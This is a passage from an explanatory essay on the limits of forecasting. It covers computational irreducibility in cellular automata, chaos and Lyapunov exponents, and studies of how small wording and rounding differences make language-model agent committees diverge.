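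The third question is about irreducibility, and the results so far don't answer it. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column can't settle permanently on one state, but as of September 2026 it was still open whether the column eventually repeats a longer pattern. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), from the same month, discusses how much computation is needed to find a single cell of the column but gives no lower bound. Rule 30 is a standard example of an irreducible process, although nobody has proved that it is one.

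### Theorems and a conjecture

Wolfram (1985) argues in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that a shortcut for predicting a system requires the forecaster to do more sophisticated computations than the system itself. This is impossible in general if the system is *universal*, meaning it can run any program given the right starting state. Suppose a forecaster could always tell, much faster than the program runs, whether a program will answer yes or no. Then someone could write a program that runs the forecaster on its own code and gives the opposite answer. The forecaster would be wrong about that program, so no such forecaster exists.

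This argument is sound, but people have drawn much stronger conclusions from it. Claims about irreducibility tend to conflate theorems about long-run behavior, theorems about parallel computing, and a conjecture of Wolfram's that goes well beyond the theorems.

The theorems about the long run concern *undecidable* questions, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. It produces small structures that travel along the row and collide, and Cook arranged them so that their collisions carry out a computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) breaks the proof into two steps. Rule 110 can imitate a large class of simple machines called cyclic tag systems, and one of these can imitate any computer. Conway's Game of Life is also universal. It runs on a two-dimensional grid, where a live cell survives if two or three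 of its eight neighbours are live and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern in Life whether it will eventually die out.

Whether a pattern will eventually die out can be undecidable because the question sets no time limit. Running the pattern for a million steps shows whether it has died out by then. A ring of $n$ cells has only $2^n$ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and nothing about its future is undecidable, although waiting for it to repeat may be impractical.

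A system's long-run behavior can also be undecidable even though its state at any given time is easy to forecast. For example, a universal computer could idle for 2 clock ticks before its first step, 4 before its second, 8 before its third, and so on. Working out its state after a million ticks would take only about 20 steps of computation, but whether it ever halts would still be undecidable.

A less artificial example comes from *Turing machines*, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One of them, Antihydra, has only six internal states. As Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, explain, two numbers are enough to describe its tape at certain moments. It starts almost at once from $(0, 4)$ and then follows this rule:

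$$(a, b) \to \begin{cases} \left(a+2,\ \tfrac{3b}{2}+2\right) & \text{if } b \text{ is even} \\[4pt] \left(a-1,\ \tfrac{3b+3}{2}\right) & \text{if } b \text{ is odd and } a > 0 \\[4pt] \text{halt} & \text{if } b \text{ is odd and } a = 0 \end{cases}$$

The pairs begin $(0,4), (2,8), (4,14), (6,23), (5,36)$. The first jump replaces 47 steps of the machine and the fifth replaces 1,209, so the shortcut saves more steps as the machine runs. Yet nobody knows whether Antihydra ever halts. If even and odd values of $b$ occurred like fair coin flips, $a$ would tend to grow and halting would be very unlikely, but this is a statistical guess that no one has proved.

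Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that forecasting Rule 110 for a definite number of steps is *P-complete*. The task is to find the state of one cell after $t$ steps from a given starting row. An ordinary computer can do this in polynomial time, since the number of cells to update grows only like $t^2$. P-completeness means that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can, with little computation, be rewritten as a Rule 110 forecast. If a very large number of processors working together could make the forecast so fast that doubling $t$ added only a little to the time, they could drastically speed up all of those problems too. Most computer scientists think that is very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

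The proof depends on Rule 110 running programs efficiently. According to *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009), researchers had assumed that Rule 110 needed exponentially more time than the computer it simulates, until Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time was enough. Combined with the argument about the self-defeating forecaster, their result means that no method can forecast Rule 110 from every starting row with as little computation as the formula for Rule 90 needs from one live cell.

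Smaller shortcuts are still possible. One can build a table that lists, for every possible pattern of $3N$ cells, the state of the middle $N$ cells after $N$ steps, and then use it to move forward $N$ steps at a time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that, because Rule 110 is universal, computing a later cell requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts".

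Wolfram conjectures that irreducibility is common. In 1985, he admitted that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems were arcane, and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only in those systems, but he proposed that they occur much more widely. By 2002, he had developed this into a principle that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. He concludes that behaviour that is neither repetitive nor nested is irreducible "in practically all" cases.

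The main evidence for computational irreducibility is that people have looked for shortcuts and failed to find them. These failures give it some support, particularly for Rule 30, where Wolfram has searched for shortcuts using statistical tests and neural networks. But it is very hard to prove that no fast program exists, and Wolfram concedes that almost all proven lower bounds are weak. His *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) reports explicit proofs that, for some small programs, no other program in the same class does the job faster, though a larger program still might.

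Failure to find a shortcut is also weak evidence that none exists if few people have looked. Dos Santos and colleagues used an AI system they built at Google DeepMind to search for rules like Antihydra's in about a thousand six-state Turing machines that were not known to either halt or run forever. It found and proved such rules for eleven machines that nobody had analysed before. Nobody knows whether those eleven machines ever halt, but the rules showed that their steps can be compressed far more than anyone had previously shown.

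### Hard cases and typical cases

A universal system carries out a hard computation from some starting states, but not necessarily from most of them or from a given one. Wolfram points out that even proving Rule 30 universal would not show how hard it is to compute the pattern it produces from a single live cell.

Hashlife, an algorithm for running the Game of Life, stores blocks of cells together with what they turn into, and looks up the answer whenever a block comes up again. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites it as an example of reusing earlier work instead of simulating every step. Hashlife can skip enormous numbers of steps when a pattern is full of repetition, but it has much less to reuse when a pattern keeps producing new blocks. Both kinds of pattern follow the same universal rule, so a forecaster can't tell which kind they have just from knowing that the rule is universal.

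The exact state may be hard to find even when averages are easy. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes the result that if a fair coin toss sets each cell in Rule 30's starting row, any given cell is live with probability exactly one half at every later step. We can see why without simulating anything. Rule 30 adds the left neighbour to something that depends only on the cell itself and its right neighbour, so flipping the left neighbour always flips the result. By the same reasoning, flipping the starting cell $t$ places to the left always flips the cell $t$ steps later. The possible starting rows therefore come in pairs, one of which makes the cell live and the other dead.

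This gives an exact statistical forecast for a rule that nobody knows how to shortcut. The forecast covers random starts, not the single live cell in Wolfram's prize questions. For the single-cell start, the evidence is only numerical: 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in the centre column are live.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and argues that irreducibility only reflects our failure to find the right variables. The motion of the air molecules in a room is extremely complicated, but the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, gives a simple relation between the air's pressure, volume and temperature. The gas law shows that a good choice of variables can make a hard problem easy. But for predicting a universal computer's answer, changing the variables doesn't get around the theorem about the self-defeating forecaster.

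### Forecasting a blurred picture

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find a simpler description for each of the 256 elementary rules to see how often one exists. They used *coarse-graining*, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some of its features.

They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and chose a way to replace each block by a single coarse cell. They then looked for a rule that would run the coarse cells on their own. Write $f$ for one step of the original rule, $P$ for the replacement of blocks, and $g$ for one step of the coarse rule. For every starting row $x$, they required

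$$P\left(f^N(x)\right) = g\left(P(x)\right)$$

Running the original rule for $N$ steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and then running the coarse rule once. If two rows look the same when blurred but later lead to different blurred rows, the attempt fails, and one has to try another block size or way of blurring. With blocks of $N$ cells, a coarse run has $1/N$ as many cells and steps.

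Coarse-graining succeeds for Rule 146, even though the rule's patterns seem random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a coarse cell as live only if all three were live. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays live only if it and both its neighbours are live, so solid stretches shrink steadily from both ends. For example, a run of 30 live cells that lines up with the blocks and has dead cells on either side makes 10 coarse cells. It loses two of them at each coarse step, so the solid run is gone after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of Rule 146, whatever the surrounding cells do.

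The blurring discards all detail smaller than a block, including some that greatly affects how the original automaton evolves. Changing a single block in the starting row of Rule 146 can make a difference that spreads through the pattern without limit. But if both versions of the block contain a dead cell, the two runs look identical after blurring. A forecaster who got that block wrong would get a growing number of individual cells wrong and still be right about every solid stretch.

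Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right, or live and dead, swapped. They didn't know whether these rules can't be coarse-grained or whether their computers were too slow to search large enough blocks. The search grows very quickly with block size, and even blocks of four cells allow more than 65,000 ways to reduce each block to live or dead.

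The figure of 240 makes the rules sound more predictable than they are, because some of the coarse descriptions contain almost no information. In Rule 110, for example, the sequence 01010 can occur only in the starting row. If a coarse cell is live when its block reads 01010 and dead otherwise, all coarse cells are dead after one step and stay dead. This forecast about a universal automaton is correct but has little use. Other descriptions keep nearly all the detail. When Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of Rule 110 in sixes without losing anything relevant to its future, they could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks, which left 63.

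Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has more useful examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives a coarse rule with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. The drivers have no objective as a group, yet one can follow the jams without following every car. The paper also covers a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. Its designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found that one way of completing it allows a coarse version that never changes. This version retains three kinds of lasting structure and omits the complicated activity around them.

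So some large-scale features of an automaton can be easy to forecast even when it has been proven universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue, from numerical experiments, that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Many of these descriptions may be as uninformative as the one for Rule 110, and their method doesn't guarantee that a description will preserve a feature someone cares about.

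### A chess engine is hard to shortcut too

The theory of irreducibility doesn't depend on whether a system has an objective, which is the main objection to using it in an argument about groups that have none. A chess engine is a competent optimizer, but predicting its exact next move may require running its entire search. Wolfram's 1985 paper lists deciding whether a player can force a win from a chess position among its examples of hard problems. A group of language-model agents that can write and run code is computationally universal, as are some groups of players learning in repeated games, but a single agent with a computer is too.

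Wolfram suspects that human thought is also irreducible. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) treats irreducibility as the basis of autonomous behaviour, which would make it a feature of agents rather than of groups without goals. The paper infers irreducibility from undecidability, but the computer that idles for longer and longer shows that undecidability doesn't guarantee irreducibility. Even if the paper is wrong about agency, an optimizer's internal workings can be as hard to shortcut as a crowd's.

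One can often predict a chess engine's move without repeating its search. Sunehag gives the example of a neural network that learned from the values an engine assigned to moves and can now play strongly without searching. Training it took a great many searches, and it doesn't always agree with the engine. But a forecaster who accepts some mistakes can do a lot of computation once and then make each later forecast with little. This method doesn't require the system to have a goal, so it might work for groups too.

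Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* shows how a goal can help with prediction even when every detail is hard to compute. Dennett imagines what different observers could predict about the chess computer built from cells in the Game of Life. He cites an estimate of ten trillion cells for a comparable machine, which would need a screen about three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

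One observer knows the rule of Life and calculates every cell, which works perfectly but takes an enormous amount of computation. Another recognises the gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and treats them as signals passing through the parts of a computer. A third knows that the computer plays chess, reads the position from the cells, and asks what a good player would do. If the opponent has left a queen undefended, this observer can predict, without calculating any cells, that the computer will take it.

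The third forecast is a kind of coarse-graining that ignores nearly all the cells and keeps only the chess moves. Unlike Israeli and Goldenfeld's descriptions, it isn't exact. It can be wrong if the program contains a mistake or a stray glider wrecks the machine, but the observer who calculates every cell would predict either failure.

The chess computer and a meaningless jumble of the same size both follow the rule of the Game of Life, so irreducibility can't explain why the chess computer is easier to forecast. It is easier because its goal tells the observer which coarse description to try. An observer of the jumble has to search for one, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did by trial and error. The search may succeed, as with traffic jams, or it may show only that the pattern 01010 never appears. Someone who doesn't know that the ten trillion cells play chess faces the same search.

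### A weaker version of step 3

The first half of step 3 is too strong. The theorems show only that if a group can run arbitrary programs efficiently, no formula can forecast its exact state from every starting point with little computation. They don't establish how many real groups can do this, how often those groups start from a state that makes forecasting hard, or whether averages and other large-scale features are also hard to forecast. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), which applies Wolfram's ideas to regulation, accordingly treats irreducibility only as a working hypothesis and says no one has demonstrated it for regulatory systems.

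Groups without an objective differ from optimizers in that an observer has no reliable hint about where to look for a shortcut. Someone who knows a competent optimizer's goal has a good idea of at least one feature that will be easy to forecast. With a group that has no objective, they have to discover which features are easy to forecast, and there may be none that they care about. Wolfram accepts that one can never know in advance how much of a system's behaviour will prove reducible, but recommends trying the traditional methods anyway. Step 4, that simulation is the only way to forecast such a group, therefore follows from irreducibility only for exact states in the hard cases.

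## How quickly do small differences grow when agents interact?

Irreducibility is a problem even for a forecaster who knows the present state exactly, and in practice nobody does. The second half of step 3 is that in many groups without an objective, small errors in an observer's knowledge of the group grow, so a forecast that starts out nearly right soon goes badly wrong. The faster the errors grow, the sooner this happens.

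### The forecast horizon

Suppose two runs of the same system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart. In many systems the gap changes by a roughly constant factor per step, at least on average and while it is still small. After $t$ steps it is

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The *Lyapunov exponent* $\lambda$ is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap grows by about 10% per step. If $\lambda$ is negative, the trajectories converge. If it is positive, the system has *sensitive dependence*, which means that tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences later. (The strict definition takes the limit of an infinitely small gap and an infinitely long run. A system with many variables has several exponents, and the largest one normally decides how long a forecast lasts.)

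Now let $\delta_0$ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the present state, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time $T$ when $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Taking logarithms gives the *forecast horizon*:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Halving the exponent $\lambda$ doubles the prediction horizon, while halving the measurement error adds only $\ln 2 / \lambda$ steps, however accurate the measurement already was.

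The horizon depends on the size of the initial error as well as on the *Lyapunov time*, $1/\lambda$, in which a gap grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the Lyapunov time is one second and a copy of a brain starts with an error a millionth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the horizon is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 14$ seconds. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) appears to confuse the two times. It reports that the Lyapunov time of chaotic neurons is typically less than a second and concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. Its broader point still holds, because even an extremely intelligent forecaster could not extend those 14 seconds by much.

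### A rule that doubles errors

The *logistic map*, $x_{t+1} = r x_t(1 - x_t)$, began as a model of insect populations. Here $x$ is the population as a share of its maximum, and $r$ sets how fast it can grow. At $r = 4$ the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

One step multiplies a small error by $|4 - 8x|$, which is almost 4 when $x$ is near 0 or 1 and almost 0 when $x$ is near one half. We can find the average growth rate by writing $x = \sin^2(\pi s)$. The next value is then $4\sin^2(\pi s)\cos^2(\pi s) = \sin^2(2\pi s)$, so each step doubles $s$. Each step therefore also doubles any small error in $s$, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

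Each step doubles $s$, which moves its binary digits one place to the left. Digits that cross the binary point stop mattering, because $\sin^2(\pi s)$ repeats whenever $s$ grows by 1. A forecaster who knows only the first 20 digits after the point therefore can't predict the value after 20 steps.

An error of one millionth reaches 0.1 after about

$$T = \frac{\ln(0.1 / 0.000001)}{\ln 2} = \frac{11.5}{0.693} \approx 17 \text{ steps}$$

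Two actual runs come close to this. If one starts at 0.3 and the other at 0.300001, the gap first exceeds 0.1 at step 18, when the values are 0.106 and 0.002. One step later they are 0.379 and 0.008. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 10 steps, since $\ln 1{,}000 / \ln 2 \approx 10$.

In a *chaotic* system, the exponent is positive and the trajectories stay within a bounded region. The gap between two trajectories grows until it is as large as the region allows, and by then a forecast is no better than picking a state at random. A positive exponent alone isn't enough. The gap between two savings accounts at 5% interest also grows exponentially, but anyone can forecast both balances.

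The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact state no longer is. For example, the logistic map at $r = 4$ spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1 in the long run, from almost any starting value. AI Impacts puts the limit for forecasting the weather at about ten days, but notes that averages of past weather still allow statistical forecasts beyond that.

### A bowl that shrinks them

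Errors shrink instead of growing in Flint's program for finding $\sqrt{2}$, which moves a guess down a slope. Near the target, each step multiplies the error by 0.984, so the exponent is $\ln 0.984 \approx -0.016$. Forecasts of where the program ends up improve with time and have no horizon.

A program that moves downhill doesn't always settle at the bottom. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) states that in a simple bowl, errors shrink only if the step size multiplied by the curvature is less than 2. With larger steps, the program overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than before. Farid also works through a curve with two valleys, which is Flint's curve on a different scale. Converted to Flint's program, Farid's figures mean that it stops settling at $\sqrt{2}$ once the step size passes 0.125. At about 0.2, it becomes chaotic and jumps between values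 near $\sqrt{2}$ and values near $-\sqrt{2}$. The program still follows the slope of the same function, but it is no longer a competent optimizer, so step 1 no longer applies to it.

### Chaos and irreducibility are different problems

A process can be chaotic without being irreducible. The logistic map at $r = 4$ has a formula for any later step:

$$x_t = \sin^2\left(2^t \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

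A forecaster who knows the starting state exactly can use a formula to calculate step 1,000 directly, but if they know it only to six decimal places, the answer will be worthless.

A process can also be irreducible without being chaotic. The circuits of a digital computer treat any voltage near the high level as a 1 and any near the low level as a 0, which removes small electrical disturbances at each step. Two identical computers with slightly different voltages will therefore run a program the same way. Yet there may be no quicker way to find out what the program does than to run it.

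Irreducibility and chaos also have different consequences for step 4, the claim that only simulation can forecast a group without an objective. If a group is irreducible but not chaotic, simulation works, and the only problem is the amount of computation it needs. If the group is chaotic, simulation is not a reliable last resort, because a simulation that starts from an imperfect measurement gives the wrong trajectory after the prediction horizon, however fast the computer is.

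### Feedback between agents

Interaction can make differences grow or shrink. Suppose Alice changes her opinion by a small amount $\delta$, and Bob responds by changing his by $g\delta$. If Alice responds to Bob in the same proportion, she changes hers by another $g^2\delta$. The $n$th response has size $g^n\delta$, so the growth exponent is $\ln g$ per response. With $g = 0.8$ the responses die away, and with $g = 1.1$ each is 10% larger than the last, until something limits the growth.

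A group's lack of an objective does not determine whether $g$ is above or below 1. Suppose two runs of Vicsek's flock have no random errors, all the headings lie close together, and every particle has the same neighbours in both runs. If each particle's heading differs by at most one degree between the runs, averaging the neighbours' headings keeps the difference to at most about one degree, so the flock does not amplify it. Testing step 3 therefore requires measuring particular groups.

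### Committees that reach different decisions

The most direct measurements on language models come from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026). In this study, committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then made a decision. The 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, offered three options each. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current views and up to 15 earlier arguments. It replied with its own argument and numbers for how strongly it favoured each option.

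A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the highest-scoring token. Shimao and colleagues first ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, at temperature 0 on a single graphics processor, with every other source of randomness switched off. When they repeated a run exactly, they got the same 20 rounds of discussion every time.

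The researchers then compared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI system and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same. Even so, the discussions diverged over the rounds and often ended in different recommendations. The researchers defined a scenario's *fragility* as the share of versions that didn't lead to the most common recommendation, so a fragility of 0.6 means that only 8 of the 20 versions led to it. Fragility was especially high in four of the scenarios.

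To measure the drift, Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round to get one point per committee. They then calculated the average distance $D(t)$ between the points of different runs and fitted a straight line to $\ln D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20. The slope of that line is their estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. It was positive in almost all of the reworded scenarios, whether or not the agents had assigned roles such as chair or guardian of rights.

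On average, the agents were already somewhat sensitive to wording, and discussion made them more so. As a baseline, each agent judged each version once, on its own. The decisions still varied with the wording, but often less than after 20 rounds of discussion, particularly in three of the four most fragile scenarios. This pattern did not hold in every setting.

The agents also saw the reworded text in every round, so the disturbance continued throughout the run. A textbook test of sensitive dependence disturbs only the starting state and then leaves the system alone. A constant influence in one direction can make two committees diverge even if the agents don't amplify anything, so the growing distances are weaker evidence of amplification than they appear to be.

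### How fast the committees drifted apart

In separate experiments, Shimao and colleagues used commercial models through their providers' online interfaces, repeating each run about 20 times with the same wording at temperature 0. The runs still differed because users don't control how a provider carries out the computation. The exponents below are for one of the health scenarios. The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini, and the mixed ones combined five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

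| Committee | Exponent per round | Rounds for a gap to double | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 | 2.4 times |

Roles increased drift among copies of one model but reduced it in the mixed committee, so the effects of different kinds of diversity are not additive.

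Differences grow more slowly in these committees than in the logistic map, where errors double at every step. At the lowest rate, the discussion ends before a gap doubles. Even at the highest rate, a gap of 0.01 would need 24 rounds to reach 0.1. Exponential growth from tiny differences therefore can't fully explain why committees reach different decisions. The gaps must already be fairly large in the early rounds, or the committees must be close to evenly split.

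The exponents also don't show that anything is being amplified, because accumulated noise could produce similar values. If each round only added a fresh random nudge to every committee's preferences, the gap between two runs would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, as it does between two people taking random steps. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of that gap over rounds 3 to 20 would have a slope of about 0.05. Two of the four exponents are about that size, and a third is smaller. The largest, 0.0947, is close to the slope of about 0.10 that a gap growing in proportion to $t$ would give. The doubling times still describe how fast the committees drifted apart.

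Shimao and colleagues accept that the repeated runs are weaker evidence of amplification than the reworded ones, because noise is present from the start. They describe their exponents as practical indices of instability over a limited number of rounds and do not claim to have proved chaos. A true Lyapunov exponent describes how gaps too small to reach any boundary grow over a very long time. In these experiments, the runs lasted only 20 rounds, and preferences over three options had little room to diverge.

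The paper's best evidence for feedback comes from changing the agents' memory. When each agent saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the estimated exponent fell in all four scenarios tested. When each agent saw only the last argument, the exponent was also below its original level in both scenarios tested. These results fit the idea that differences grow because agents keep reusing one another's arguments, although some divergence remained. Removing the instructions for the chair, whose role was to synthesize the discussion, also lowered the estimated exponent in all five scenarios tested, most clearly in two of them.

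### Near-ties between words

Two of the researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, later looked for the point at which a discussion splits in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026). They used the same small model and a debate about how to pay for universal health coverage. They reasoned that a tiny disturbance can change the text only where two candidate tokens have almost the same score. For example, it can swap "cost" and "price" if they score 8.01 and 8.00, but not if they score 8.01 and 3.

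They therefore compared *low-margin* positions, where the top two scores were close, with *high-margin* positions, where they were far apart. At each position they added a push to the model's internal state in a late layer and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The tokens changed in 604 of 5,120 low-margin trials (about 12%) and in none of 2,560 high-margin trials. Some of the pushes were not small, as they were as large as the internal state. Without the two largest sizes, the tokens still changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials (about 4%) and in none of 1,920 high-margin trials.

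The direction of the push also mattered. Pushes designed to narrow the gap between the top two tokens changed the text in 43% of trials, while equally large pushes in the opposite direction changed it in 2.5%. This is strong evidence that the text splits where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

Once a different word is in the transcript, all the other agents read it. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the branched discussions run to the end. The wording stayed different in all of them, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and three of those ended with a different final decision. The 15 were selected cases, so 3 in 15 isn't an estimate of how often a near-tie changes a decision in practice.

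Runs of a single model can split in the same way. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made a tiny change to the numerical form of a prompt and had one small model reason from it at temperature 0. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical text, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then a single token changed and the texts quickly diverged. A single model also has a feedback loop, because its earlier words become part of its input, just as committee members' words become input for one another.

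The formula $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ fits this pattern badly because the difference stays at zero and then jumps. Jaca and colleagues couldn't get a robust estimate of the exponent, and they use the number of tokens before the first difference as a more reliable measure. Farid lists measuring the growth of errors from token to token as an open problem. A language model may therefore match a forecaster's prediction word for word for a while and then depart from it with no gradual drift to warn the forecaster.

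Less memory can make runs diverge sooner. Jaca and colleagues limited how many previous tokens a single model could use. With a very short window, the runs diverged almost at once, and with a long one they diverged after a delay. With a medium window they never diverged, because the disturbed prompt had left the window before it could change a token. Shimao and colleagues reduced drift in the cases they tried by cutting the committees' memory, but the single-model results suggest that this may not hold generally.

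### Where the first nudge comes from

The researchers introduced the disturbance deliberately in these experiments, but rounding errors in ordinary use can have the same effect. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ comes out as 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ comes out as 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and the order may differ between machines or between runs.

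In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) traced how such errors develop inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed the numerical input by tiny amounts and found three regimes. The smallest changes usually disappeared in rounding, and the output stayed exactly the same. Somewhat larger changes could set off an avalanche of rounding errors in the early layers, which grew until they dominated the result. With still larger changes, the real difference in the input outweighed the rounding errors.

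Even an avalanche usually changes the scores without changing which token wins. To see when the winner changes too, Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the input until two tokens were almost tied. They then tried a fine grid of further changes, none larger than a hundred-millionth in either direction. Neighbouring grid points had different winning tokens about 16% of the time. The top token would normally have a clear lead, so the 16% figure shows how erratic the output is near a tie, not how often near-ties occur.

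More precise arithmetic moved the unstable regime to smaller disturbances but did not remove it. The committees on a single processor produced identical runs because they made the same rounding errors every time. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many of the failures of multi-agent systems, but they tested only single models.

This helps to explain why setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee repeatable runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs of AI agents and finds that a temperature of 0 never reduced the variation in their success rates and sometimes increased it. But totals can be steady even when runs differ. *MemCode* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a question-answering system using GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 were not identical, but the number of correct answers varied by only 13 out of 1,540 across six of them.

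### When interaction damps differences, and when it changes the averages

In some groups of language models, a disturbance shrinks as it spreads. *ValueFlow* (2026) arranges agents in layers of five, with each layer reading the answers of the one before, and disturbs only the values expressed by the first layer. The effect fades from layer to layer, quickly for values on which individual agents are hard to sway and slowly for those on which they are easily swayed, as one would expect if $g$ were below 1 in every case. However, information flows only forwards in this arrangement, so a later layer can't pass the disturbance back to an earlier one, whereas committee members can pass it back to each other.

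Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, compared groups that had a lot of feedback with groups that had little. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described the same strategic personality to the agents in either plain or more descriptive wording. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98% of the time with the plain wording and 23% with the descriptive wording.

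The same change of wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against four simple programmed opponents, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Three of the programs choose moves that don't depend on what the agent does, so they can't feed a change in its behavior back to it. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether interaction amplifies a difference therefore depends on the model, even when the game and the wording are the same.

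These figures are averages over 30 runs per condition, so the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about statistical forecasts too. The logistic map has dependable long-run frequencies because its rule stays fixed while the starting value varies. Changing how researchers describe an agent is more like changing the rule, which can change the frequencies. Someone who measured 98% cooperation over many runs with one wording and expected the same with the other would have been badly wrong.

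A second experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how a coarse measure can hide such a change. They put 100 agents on a simulated social network and described the agents' personalities either in bullet points or in prose. With GPT-5.2, agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or staying silent, under both formats 99.7% of the time, but when they interacted with someone, they picked the same target only 55% of the time. With prose, they interacted more often with agents who held other opinions, and the network ended up less divided by opinion. For two of the other three models, the final change in division was too small to distinguish from chance.

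### Would an objective have held the groups together?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of lacking an objective, since every committee member was there to help choose a policy and the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs. The results show only what interaction can do to small differences. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, well behind the leading models of late 2026, and may be more easily swayed by wording.

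The committees had to make a recommendation, but their task did not specify which of the three options was best, so the agents had no reason to return to a particular option after a disturbance. With a clear right answer, different discussions might come back to the same recommendation. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents both kinds of question, under the same discussion rules, and comparing how fast the runs separate.

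Research on training neural networks gives some idea of what an objective does and doesn't stabilize. Training is an optimization process that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a task. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both identically, with no randomness. The copies reliably reached different solutions if the change came early in training, but not if it came later. The distance between their weights did not grow exponentially, so a single Lyapunov exponent would describe this sensitivity poorly. But Kwok and colleagues trained the networks long enough for them to perform about equally well. An observer who knew the objective could have forecast the copies' performance but not their final weights.

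## What happens when every agent has a goal but the group has none?

Three friends are choosing where to eat. Ann likes curry best, then pizza, then sushi. Ben ranks them pizza, sushi, curry, and Cara ranks them sushi, curry, pizza. Ann and Cara prefer curry to pizza, Ann and Ben prefer pizza to sushi, and Ben and Cara prefer sushi to curry. If they change plans whenever two of them want to, they switch from curry to sushi, then to pizza, then back to curry, and never settle on a choice.

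This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. Each friend has a clear objective, but no ranking of the three dinners fits the group's choices, because it would have to put curry above pizza, pizza above sushi and sushi above curry. No potential function fits them either, because its value would have to rise at every change of plan and still return to where it started.

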